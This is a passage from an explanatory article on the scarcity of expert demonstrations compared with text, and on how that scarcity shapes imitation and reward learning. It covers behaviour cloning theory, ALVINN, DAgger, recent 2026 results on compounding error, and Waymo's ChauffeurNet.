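# Why expert demonstrations are scarcer than text, and what that does to imitation and reward learning

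## What a demonstration is, and why text is plentiful and demonstrations are not

Imitation learning methods train a machine to perform a task by copying recordings of someone who can already do it. In reward learning, an algorithm first infers from human behaviour or judgements what counts as doing the task well, then trains the machine to do well by that standard. Researchers have applied both to cars, helicopters, robot arms, video games and chatbots. In most of these fields, records of skilled human performance are far rarer and more expensive than the text that developers use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

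### One drive to the supermarket

Suppose a woman drives from her house to the supermarket in a car with a camera behind the windscreen. Ten times a second, a computer stores the camera image, the angle of the steering wheel and the positions of the pedals. The resulting file is a demonstration, which is a recording of what someone could observe and what they did at each moment of a task. The wheel angles and pedal positions are the action labels. One complete recorded run, here the whole drive, is called a trajectory or an episode.

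A policy is the rule that chooses an action from what the machine observes. It is usually a neural network; in the car, images go in and a steering angle and pedal positions come out. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains the network to predict the driver's action from the observation. Write $o_t$ for the image at moment $t$, $a_t$ for what the driver did, and $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ for the output of a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes

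$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

as small as possible over all the recorded moments. This is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure that also trains a network to name the animal in a photograph, with the driver's action as the right answer.

A low prediction error on the recordings doesn't guarantee good driving. On the road, the policy's own steering determines what the camera shows next, and small mistakes can carry the car into situations that the recordings never showed, where the policy makes larger ones (compounding error). Testing the policy while it steers is called a closed-loop test. The result depends heavily on coverage, which is how much of what the car will meet appears in the demonstrations.

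Reward learning instead uses the same drive to estimate a reward, a numerical score in which lane position, following distance and journey time each carry some weight. The evidence is that the driver kept to her lane, left a gap behind a lorry, slowed down near the school and still arrived in twelve minutes. Learning a reward from demonstrations like this is called inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrated drive scores at least as well as the alternatives. Many rewards meet that condition, including one that scores every drive zero, so each method adds a further assumption to choose among them. Rewards can also be learned from judgements, as when a passenger watches two drives and picks the better one.

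A reward can't steer a car by itself. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to train a policy by trial and error: the car drives, the algorithm scores the result, and it adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The car is then not limited to the exact situations in the recording, but it needs somewhere to fail without serious consequences, such as a simulator.

### Why text accumulates by itself

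People do the work of writing for their own reasons, such as to inform one another, sell things, argue or complain, and hardly ever to train a language model. The text remains when they have finished, and copying it costs almost nothing. In *Will we run out of data* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, about three quarters of an English word.

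Text also comes already labelled. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that a developer can take any existing text, give the model part of it, and have the model predict what comes next. A twenty-word sentence yields nineteen such exercises, and nobody has to mark them. In terms of the supermarket drive example, the preceding words are the observation and the next word is the action label. The web is in effect a huge set of demonstrations of writing, and the first stage of training a language model is behaviour cloning of writers. The label is also complete, because the written word is everything the writer did on the page, whereas a photograph of a hand on a steering wheel shows only part of a turn.

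Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, the research institute's summary of a paper by Villalobos and colleagues, put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from roughly 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web and judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss. They then multiplied what remained several times over, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once, so the 300 trillion includes repeats.

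Epoch AI's 2022 estimate was far lower, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. It raised the estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can outperform collections of books and papers, and that repeating text does little harm. The 2024 figure appears to be the latest, and Potter still relied on it in October 2026. Epoch AI projects that developers will have used the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, but that stock is several hundred trillion tokens.

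### What a usable demonstration needs

A recording of a person at work must meet more conditions than a web page does before a machine can learn from it as directly as a language model learns from text.

1. It has to hold the observations on which the performer acted. If the driver brakes because she hears a siren, and the car records no sound, the file shows her braking for no reason. For a robot the observations usually include the state of its own joints as well as camera images.
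2. It has to hold action labels. The Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, put the contents of YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry and otherwise handling objects. He nevertheless judged it unreliable for teaching robots, because nobody can yet recover precise finger and object motion in three dimensions from flat video. Handling a glass of water leaves less than a millimetre of room for error.
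3. The embodiment, meaning the body, sensors and controls, has to match that of the machine, or someone has to find a translation. A small car's steering angles would put a lorry in the ditch, and a five-fingered hand does things that a two-jawed gripper can't. Roboticists therefore lean on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly while a computer records its sensors and motions. Potter counts the close match to the robot's real abilities as the method's main benefit.
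4. The demonstrator has to be competent, and competent with the equipment at hand. Teleoperators often feel nothing of the object they are moving, and Potter understands that only a fraction of what they record proves useful for training. Experts can't always write their skill down instead. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes a Harvard graduate student who has implanted lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times and who, when the reporter asked what makes a good operation, said that you go by "vibes".
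5. Somebody has to perform the task in real time. The file copies as cheaply as a web page does, but each new performance takes as long as the task takes. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg pointed out that eight hours of teleoperation produce eight hours of data. The robot costs money as well.
6. Whoever owns the record has to permit its use. Text has this problem too: Epoch AI left private messages out of its estimate partly for legal reasons, and Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text* describes technology companies racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. A recording of someone tidying her kitchen raises the further difficulty that it shows the inside of her home.

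Few people produce such records for their own purposes. Drivers come closest, since they drive anyway and a manufacturer can fit the sensors to the car. Hardly anyone operates a robot remotely to fold towels except to make training data.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's editorial, which the journal *Science Robotics* published in August 2025, turned this difference into a number. He put the text and images behind current vision-language models (language models that also take in pictures) at about 100,000 years of human reading and viewing. The text part is easy to reconstruct. Take 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024, and a reader who gets through 250 words a minute and never stops to sleep:

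$$15 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens} \times 0.75 = 11.25 \times 10^{12}\ \text{words}$$

$$\frac{11.25 \times 10^{12}\ \text{words}}{250\ \text{words per minute}} = 45 \times 10^{9}\ \text{minutes}$$

$$\frac{45 \times 10^{9}}{60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 86{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI's conversion of 0.8 words per token gives about 91,000 years instead. Reading eight hours a day would take three times as long. The full 300 trillion tokens, including repeats, would take 1.7 million years.

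Goldberg compared this with the largest teleoperated robot dataset then reported, which held about one year of recording. Many robots and operators working in parallel gathered it in less than a year. Companies have since reported larger datasets. The ratio in Goldberg's comparison is about 100,000 to one. MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar* (2025), announcing a talk by Goldberg that November, also gives the gap as this ratio.

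Goldberg also concluded that, at current rates of collection, a robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years. That follows only if the world keeps adding one year of recording per year, and the rate of collection is the easiest part of the argument to change. A thousand robots under continuous teleoperation would need a century. The amount of text being compared also varies. The editorial counts the text and images in training sets, whereas in the interview with The Robot Report Goldberg described working out how long it would take to read all the text on the internet. By the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues, the indexed web holds about 34 times as much text as a training set of 15 trillion tokens, and the whole internet, at 3,100 trillion tokens, holds about 200 times as much.

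### Seconds, tokens and bytes

A more basic problem is that text and robot recordings are measured in different units. Our World in Data (2026) notes that dataset size has no universal measure, so developers may count tokens for text, pictures for image models and clips for video. Comparing a library with a robot's recordings therefore requires a conversion rate between tokens and seconds. Measuring the library by reading time sets this rate implicitly. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 5.6 tokens a second, so the comparison treats one second of robot recording as equal to about 5.6 tokens of text.

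Others have used different rates. Epoch AI counted a second of video as about 30 tokens in order to compare the web's video with its text. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT*, an essay by the roboticist Chris Paxton, counts one valuable token per camera frame at ten frames a second, then divides by ten because no robot is doing something useful all the time. Paxton notes that each image takes up hundreds of tokens inside a model, but he assumes that most of them are worthless. The table applies each rate to the same 15 trillion tokens.

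| Exchange rate | Tokens per second of recording | Years of recording equal to 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading speed | 5.6 | 86,000 |
| Epoch AI's rate for video | 30 | 16,000 |
| Paxton: one useful token per frame | 10 | 48,000 |
| The same, with his tenfold discount for wasted time | 1 | 475,000 |
| Every image token at full value (100 per image, ten images a second) | 1,000 | 475 |

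The answers span a factor of a thousand because the judgement of how much a second of video is worth changes from row to row, while the facts about robots and text stay the same.

Paxton's own estimate used a smaller target, the 2 trillion tokens of the older Llama 2, and came to about 70,000 robot-years. He then divided by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people, which brought the time down to 0.7 years and the cost to roughly a billion dollars. He acknowledges that the estimate rests on many guesses. The two tenfold savings multiply only if simulation and human video each provide something that the other doesn't.

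The ranking reverses when data is measured in bytes instead of time. Four years of childhood are less than one twenty-thousandth of the 86,000 years, but Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports a claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models.

Both figures are right, but most of those bytes add little new information. A camera over a table records nearly the same picture from one frame to the next. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that successive moments of robot experience are highly correlated, so the raw files are enormous but their density of information is probably low. When people write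 text, they have already selected what people care about. Video from a camera pointed out of a window has no such selection, and a model trained to predict the whole picture can use all its computation on the clouds and none on the pedestrians.

Text contains padding too. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit* (2024) puts the raw files of Common Crawl, the largest public copy of the web, at 100 trillion tokens or more and describes them as full of junk and duplicates. Developers filter out much of this before training, so the 15 trillion tokens have already been cleaned, whereas the year of robot recordings may not have been.

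When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how his company's data compared with internet-scale training sets, Levine did not give a token count. He thought a better comparison was with the datasets for multimodal training, which mix text with images and other media, and said his company's data was smaller by "between one and two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. Goldberg's gap is at least a thousand times larger. Levine was recalling the figure offhand, has a robotics company to build, and named neither the datasets nor the unit. Still, his figure deserves weight because comparing video-heavy recordings with other data that contain pictures avoids the worst of the exchange-rate problem. Asked whether robots will need 100 or 1,000 times more data, Levine said nobody knows. He would rather ask how much data a robot needs before it can do useful work, because after that it can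 be recorded while working.

Any of these estimates could also be too low. Goldberg expects robots to need much more data than language models did. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that English sentences are strings of words from a working vocabulary of about 20,000, and that a body can move in vastly more ways than those words can form sentences.

People learn from far less language than language models do, which is evidence against treating the size of a model's training set as a requirement. *The sample efficiency black hole* puts the language that a person meets between birth and adulthood at about 200 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, that is 10,000 hours of reading, or a little over a year nonstop, which is about as long as the robot dataset that looked so small. The essay also notes that a person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Present training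 methods use fifteen trillion tokens, but we can infer little from that about how much a better method would need.

### Variety

Even if everyone agreed on a unit, the amount of data would not show how varied it is. Goldberg's editorial gives the example of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, which collected 22 years of robot data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Measured in hours, this is more than twenty times the largest teleoperated dataset he cites. The company has used the data to move from sorting packages to stacking them, but none of it shows a robot handling laundry. Paxton similarly complains that most of the world's four million industrial robots repeat one motion in one place, and he regards diversity of tasks and surroundings as the most important thing to scale.

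Patel pointed out to Levine that language models picked up unplanned abilities from internet text that nobody set out to collect, whereas a robot dataset contains roughly what someone decided to record. Levine replied that unplanned abilities also come from combining familiar pieces in new ways. He described a laundry-folding robot that accidentally pulled two T-shirts from the bin, started folding one, and threw the other back when it got in the way, which nobody at the company had expected. This is one anecdote, and the recordings may well have included a similar moment. If Levine is right, though, a varied dataset can be worth more than its episodes taken separately, and extra hours of the same task add little. He conceded that his company did not yet know which kinds of variety to pay for.

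### Three kinds of scarcity

"Not enough demonstrations" can thus describe three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Demonstrations may be scarce because too few performances are recorded. People regularly perform the task well, but no instrument stores what they observed together with what they did. Video without action labels is one example, because it shows the performance but lacks the record of actions that a usable demonstration needs. More money, cheaper sensors and methods that recover the missing labels all help with this shortage.

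There may be too few good demonstrators. Few people can operate on a mouse's brain, for example, and more recording equipment would not increase their number. Hiring less skilled people adds hours of demonstrations but can make the policy worse, because behaviour cloning copies errors as well as correct actions.

There may also be too few recordings of the situations that matter. A thousand drives to the same supermarket add little to what one drive shows, and perhaps none of them includes a child running into the road. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* recounts a debate in which Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, raised the equivalent problem for robots. Her group fits volunteers with sensors while they cook, partly to catch the rare but critical moments, and trains robots to recover when an ingredient slips or a tool sits badly.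 Her opponent, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL, doubted that collection could ever keep up with the endless variability of physical tasks. Recording for longer is a slow way to find rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, 5,000 extra hours contain, on average, half an example. Skill makes this shortage worse, because a careful driver rarely drifts towards the verge and her recordings therefore rarely show how to steer back from it.

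## ALVINN: learning to steer from a few minutes of driving

Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into the problem of missing recoveries around 1990 while training a neural network to steer a van. He called the system ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The van was the university's Navlab, a converted Chevrolet carrying a camera, a laser range finder and several computers.

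The first version of ALVINN learned without any human driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a network that took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, an 8 by 32 grid of distances from the range finder, and one number for whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment before. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs represented steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right.

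Pomerleau trained this network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. Photographing real roads in enough different conditions would have been difficult, and he would have had to start again if the camera moved. Each picture's label was the curve, calculated from geometry, that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A colleague's conventional program drove the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but programs of that kind had taken the university's engineers many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour.

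A computer needed about six hours to draw the synthetic pictures, the network steered badly on bends sharper than the ones in them, and roads with several lanes would have required a far more elaborate picture generator. By 1991 Pomerleau was training the network on a person's driving instead.

### Fifty pictures

The later network, which Pomerleau described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, was much smaller. It had 960 camera pixels as inputs, five intermediate units and 30 steering outputs, with about 4,950 connections between them. Pomerleau did not train it to switch on one output and leave the rest at zero. The target for output $i$ was

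$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

where $d_i$ is that output's distance from the driver's steering direction, counted in units. This makes a small hill of activity, and the computer steered by the hill's centre of mass. Two slightly different views of a road then require only slightly different outputs, which makes the task easier to learn.

A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes, roughly a third of a mile, while the onboard computer trained the network. During the drive, the computer took a small picture, read the steering direction and adjusted the network's weights about 50 times. The person therefore provided only about 50 examples, each a picture paired with a steering direction.

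Afterwards the network could drive the same road, including stretches it had not been trained on, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. These networks drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction.

### The driver was too good

Fifty unaltered pictures would not have been enough. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the pictures never showed how to steer back after drifting. Pomerleau had already warned in 1989 that a network would need examples of such recoveries as well as of accurate driving. The network could also lose what it had learned about bends during a long straight stretch, because the pictures were nearly identical.

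He had the computer simulate swerves instead of asking the driver to make them. It shifted each picture seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, to produce the views the camera would have had from up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line. It moved nearby parts of the road further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction for each shifted picture to allow for the displacement.

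The rule from the 1989 version gives an idea of how large these corrections are. Suppose the van is one metre to the side of the centre on a straight road, points along it, and has to reach the centre seven metres ahead. It must follow an arc with a radius of

$$\frac{7^2 + 1^2}{2 \times 1} = 25\ \text{metres}$$

which is a firm turn. Nothing in five minutes of careful driving down a straight road would have contained one.

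Each original picture became 15 training examples, and the driver had given the answer for only one of them. To deal with repetition, the computer kept a stock of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them with each new picture. It threw out the ten that the network already handled best, which were mostly straight road, and five at random. The random removals kept the driver's occasional steering mistakes from piling up in the stock.

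This remedy works because, for a van on a flat road, it is easy to calculate what the camera would have seen from one metre to the left and what a competent driver would then have done. Neither calculation is simple for a robot hand that has let a cup slip. Waymo later added similar synthetic disturbances to recorded drives in its ChauffeurNet system.

### How small errors add up

Two decades after ALVINN, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm missing recoveries can do. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, the loss is the number of bad steps, and the expert makes none. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy and the expert choose differently at step $t$ in situations that the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. A test on recorded demonstrations measures $\varepsilon$.

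1. Until the first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert could have reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
2. After that disagreement, the policy may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. The test says nothing about its accuracy there, so assume the worst, which is that every remaining step is bad. The cost is then at most $T$.
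3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \times T = T \times T\varepsilon = \varepsilon T^2$$

Suppose instead that the policy is as accurate in the situations it drifts into as in those the expert encountered, and that each mistake spoils only one step. It then takes $\varepsilon T$ bad steps on average.

At ten decisions a second, 100 seconds of driving takes 1,000 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the linear formula gives one bad step over that run, while the quadratic formula gives 1,000, so it allows failure at every step. A policy can do this badly. If it is always wrong at the first step and agrees with the expert at the other 999, its average error rate is 0.001, but on a task with no way to recover, the first mistake makes all 1,000 steps bad. Errors do less harm when they are spread evenly over the run. A policy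 with a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, and no ability to recover, makes about 368 bad steps on average.

The difference affects how many demonstrations someone has to record. Keeping the average at one bad step in 1,000 requires an error rate of one in a thousand under the linear formula and one in a million under the quadratic formula. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, the quadratic formula requires a thousand times as many demonstrations.

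### DAgger: label the learner's own mistakes

ALVINN's computer generated the situations that were missing from the demonstrations. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, an algorithm that finds such situations by running the policy.

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
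2. Let the current policy perform the task, and store every situation that it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the action that he or she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert controls a random share of the steps in the early rounds, when the policy is still so poor that it reaches situations a better policy would never reach.

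Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies exceeds the expert's cost by no more than about $u T \varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations collected. It may be higher than the old $\varepsilon$, because one policy now has to handle both smooth driving and recoveries. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, $u$ is a few steps. On a cliff road, a wrong turn can be impossible to recover from and ruin the rest of the journey, so $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the quadratic one.

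They tested it on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and set the steering five times a second. A human player supplied the correct steering. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps from the player brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and after 15 rounds it never fell. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

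The second game was Super Mario Bros. The cloned policy often got stuck with Mario pressed against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to an obstacle. More demonstrations didn't help here either. After DAgger collected examples of these situations with the correct actions, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The optional variant did slightly better than the plain one (3,030 against 2,980), possibly because the expert's occasional interventions freed Mario and led to more varied data.

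Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help predict the next letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The gain was small because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, unlike a wrong turn in driving, which changes the whole view.

### What DAgger asks of the expert

Each lap in the racing game produced about 1,000 labels, so 15 rounds took about 15,000. At five labels a second, that is 50 minutes of steady attention, ten times as long as ALVINN's driver spent at the wheel. Mario needed 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, which would take a person about five and a half hours at the same pace. A planning program supplied the Mario labels instead. It could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each button press. Such a program can produce labels with almost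 no human effort, but none exists for most of the tasks that people want robots to learn.

The labelling is also awkward for a human. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, feels the car respond, and eases off. Under DAgger, the policy controls the car and her wheel has no effect. If the car is drifting left and she turns right, it keeps drifting, and she will probably turn further than she would in a car that responded. The computer then stores the exaggerated angle as the correct answer. She could label stored images afterwards, but without the sense of speed and movement that she normally steers by. Ross and colleagues did not measure how much such labels differ from real steering. On a public road, someone also has to let the policy drift towards the ditch to collect the label. Many later robotics projects let the human take over when the machine goes wrong and record the correction.

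### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard reason for going to this trouble. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), argued that much of the apparent disadvantage came from the analysis. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, in which the policy gives each possible action a probability and training minimises

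$$\sum_{t} \log \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

over the recorded moments. The penalty is large when the policy gave a low probability to what the expert did. Developers train language models with the same loss.

A simplified version of the argument shows why the length of the task can drop out. Suppose there are $N$ candidate policies, one of them is the expert's own, and none of them involves chance. Training keeps any candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of $n$ demonstrations. Consider a candidate that would disagree somewhere in a fraction $p$ of all runs. Each demonstration has a probability $p$ of exposing it, so it survives all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $N$ candidates, the probability that any candidate this bad survives is at most $Ne^{-pn}$. To push that below a small number $\delta$, it is enough that

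$$p \geq \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

Any surviving policy therefore disagrees with the expert in at most about $\ln(N/\delta)/n$ of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If $R$ is the highest possible score for a whole run, the expected loss is at most $R\ln(N/\delta)/n$. Foster and colleagues' theorem has the same form with a larger constant. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the run if the only reward is a single point for finishing, but it grows linearly with length if every step earns a point, because $R$ then equals the number of steps, $T$.

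This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose result takes the error rate per step as given and bounds the resulting loss in performance. The policy that is always wrong at the first step has an error rate of only 0.001, yet a single demonstration would expose it. So a policy can have a low error rate even though a handful of full recordings would rule it out.

The result depends on several conditions.

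- The expert's policy has to be among the candidates. If the expert acts on something that the policy can't observe, or in a way that it can't represent, no candidate matches.
- One network has to serve for every step, as is usual in practice. With a separate policy for each step, $\ln N$ grows with $T$, and the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a point.
- The expert has to be deterministic, which means always choosing the same action in the same situation. With an expert who varies, the loss generally falls only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

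Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method of querying the expert, including DAgger, can improve on plain behaviour cloning for every set of candidates. They note that access to an expert for queries can be expensive or impossible to get. Neither of DAgger's two games clearly met the first condition, though, so its gains there are compatible with the theorem. The Mario planner read the game's internal state, which the policy couldn't see, and in the other game, a linear function of a tiny image is very unlikely to reproduce a human player's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues think that the benefits of querying experts are probably real, and that present theory is too coarse to explain them.

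Their experiments fit the theory. They cloned policies for a simulated two-legged walker over runs of 50 to 500 steps, and for an Atari game over runs of 50 to 300 steps. After they rescaled the score for run length, the number of demonstrations determined how well the cloned policies did, and longer runs were no harder.

The formula describes how the number of demonstrations needed grows with the length of the task, but it is much less useful for predicting how many a given machine needs. If each of ALVINN's 4,950 weights could take 256 values, $\ln N$ would be about 27,000, and the simplified bound would guarantee nothing until someone had recorded more than 27,000 complete drives, whereas Pomerleau needed only one.

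### Steering angles are not words

The elimination argument depends on exact agreement. That is reasonable for words or button presses, but a steering angle is continuous. A policy that outputs 3.001 degrees where the driver chose 3 has disagreed, and this will happen in every run, so $p$ equals one however many demonstrations there are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate certain smooth functions to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, while its chance of hitting the right value exactly remains zero.

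The policy then makes small errors all the time, and what matters is whether they grow. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the error during a run is at least proportional to

$$1.05^{T} \times \varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling, where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that a learner can reach on the expert's own recordings. After 100 steps the multiplier is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000. They had chosen tasks that look easy. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades away quickly.

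The proof considers two possible vans whose steering responds differently, each with its own expert driver. The correction that reduces a wobble in one van amplifies it in the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which van the learner has. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the driver. Any smooth policy that imitates the driver well will destabilise one of the vans.

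This negative result differs from the result of Foster and colleagues mainly in the kind of action. A learner can imitate the expert exactly if it chooses from a finite set of actions, but not if actions vary continuously. The negative result also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds, can't try anything out, and must produce a smooth policy that uses only the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise added. It holds however the learner uses the recordings, so inverse reinforcement learning faces the same limit unless the learner can practise.

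Relaxing these assumptions can remove the problem. A policy may choose several actions at once before observing again (action chunking), or choose randomly among several plausible actions in a way that depends on the situation. In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues found that both techniques reduced the build-up of error, though over a long run even random control inputs did better than every learned policy. They also proved that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. ALVINN's shifted pictures created this kind of spread artificially, 1.75 metres to each side. If the system itself is unstable, however, there are tasks that no method can learn from recordings alone.

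### Results from 2026

An obvious response is to round each angle to one of a finite number of values, as many robot systems do so that they can use the same networks as language models. Simchowitz and colleagues had warned that the rounding error could grow exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, found that the effect of rounding grows only as a power of $T$ if the system is stable and the expert chooses from nearly the same mix of actions in similar situations. Simple rounding to evenly spaced values meets the second condition more readily than schemes in which a network learns its own set of values. The two camps' results are therefore compatible, but only under an assumption about the expert that is hard to check from recordings.

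Researchers also still disagree about the value of asking the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), titled in reply to Foster and colleagues, argues that when the expert's answers are noisy, as human labels usually are, the learner should act and the expert should respond.

The low-level controller that turns a policy's target positions into movement also affects the robot's risk of failure. Seo (2026) analysed this effect in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* and found that a soft, heavily damped controller gives the best guarantee against failure and a stiff, lightly damped one the worst. A policy with lower prediction error on held-out recordings may therefore fail more often than another when run on a robot.

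Action chunking looks less like a solution to compounding error than it did in 2025. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in smooth, deterministic systems, chunking reduces compounding error no more than choosing each action from an older observation does. With chunks of $k$ actions, the error over $T$ steps can grow as $(k+1)^{T/k}$, which is slower than the $2^T$ growth without chunking but still exponential.

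*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested how much compounding error explains why robots do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. More data changed this advantage only modestly, though it should have removed most of it if compounding error were the main reason. Compounding error played a significant part only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. It mattered more whether the expert's actions depended only on the current state. People also act on what they remember and intend, and more recordings of the same kind can't give a policy access to either.

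## Waymo: half a million hours of driving, with rare events still missing

A company with a fleet of cars can collect far more demonstrations than a robotics laboratory can, because people drive anyway. In 2018, Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported training on two months of recorded driving, a figure that had grown to more than fifty years in its 2025 report. Its researchers kept looking for ways to supplement the recordings throughout this period, because dangerous moments remained rare in them.

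### ChauffeurNet: sixty days of good driving

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used about 60 days of continuous expert driving, about 17,000 times the five minutes that ALVINN's driver spent at the wheel. The abstract lists 30 million training examples, but the description of the data lists 26 million, which matches one example every fifth of a second for 60 days.

They also gave the network an easier task than ALVINN's. A separate perception system turned camera and laser data into a top-down drawing of an area 80 metres by 80 metres, showing lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the planned route and other road users. From this drawing and the car's own recent positions, the network predicted where the car should be at ten moments over the next two seconds. Another program worked out the steering and braking.

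Plain imitation still failed in simulation. The network could follow a lane and stop at a red light, but on narrow streets it hit parked cars or got stuck behind them even when it had room to pass. One cause was compounding error, and another was that the network's input included the car's recent positions. A car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so the network can predict an expert's stop at a stop sign by extending the recent motion. When the network itself drives, no expert starts the braking, so the car runs the sign. More recordings would not remove this shortcut, because it would work on them too. Bansal and colleagues deleted the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the sign.

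To address compounding error, Waymo's researchers did what Pomerleau had done, with better tools. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. The second half of each curve shows how to get back to the recorded path. They discarded curves too tight for a car to follow and gave the rest a tenth of the weight of real driving, so that the network would not learn to swerve. The view from above made these examples easier to create, since moving a box on a drawing is much simpler than working out what a camera would have seen.

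Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose. They had added losses that penalise bad outcomes whatever the expert did. Let $B(x,y)$ be the network's estimate of how likely its car is to cover the point $(x,y)$ at some future moment, and let $O(x,y)$ be 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. For a drawing $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the collision loss is

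$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

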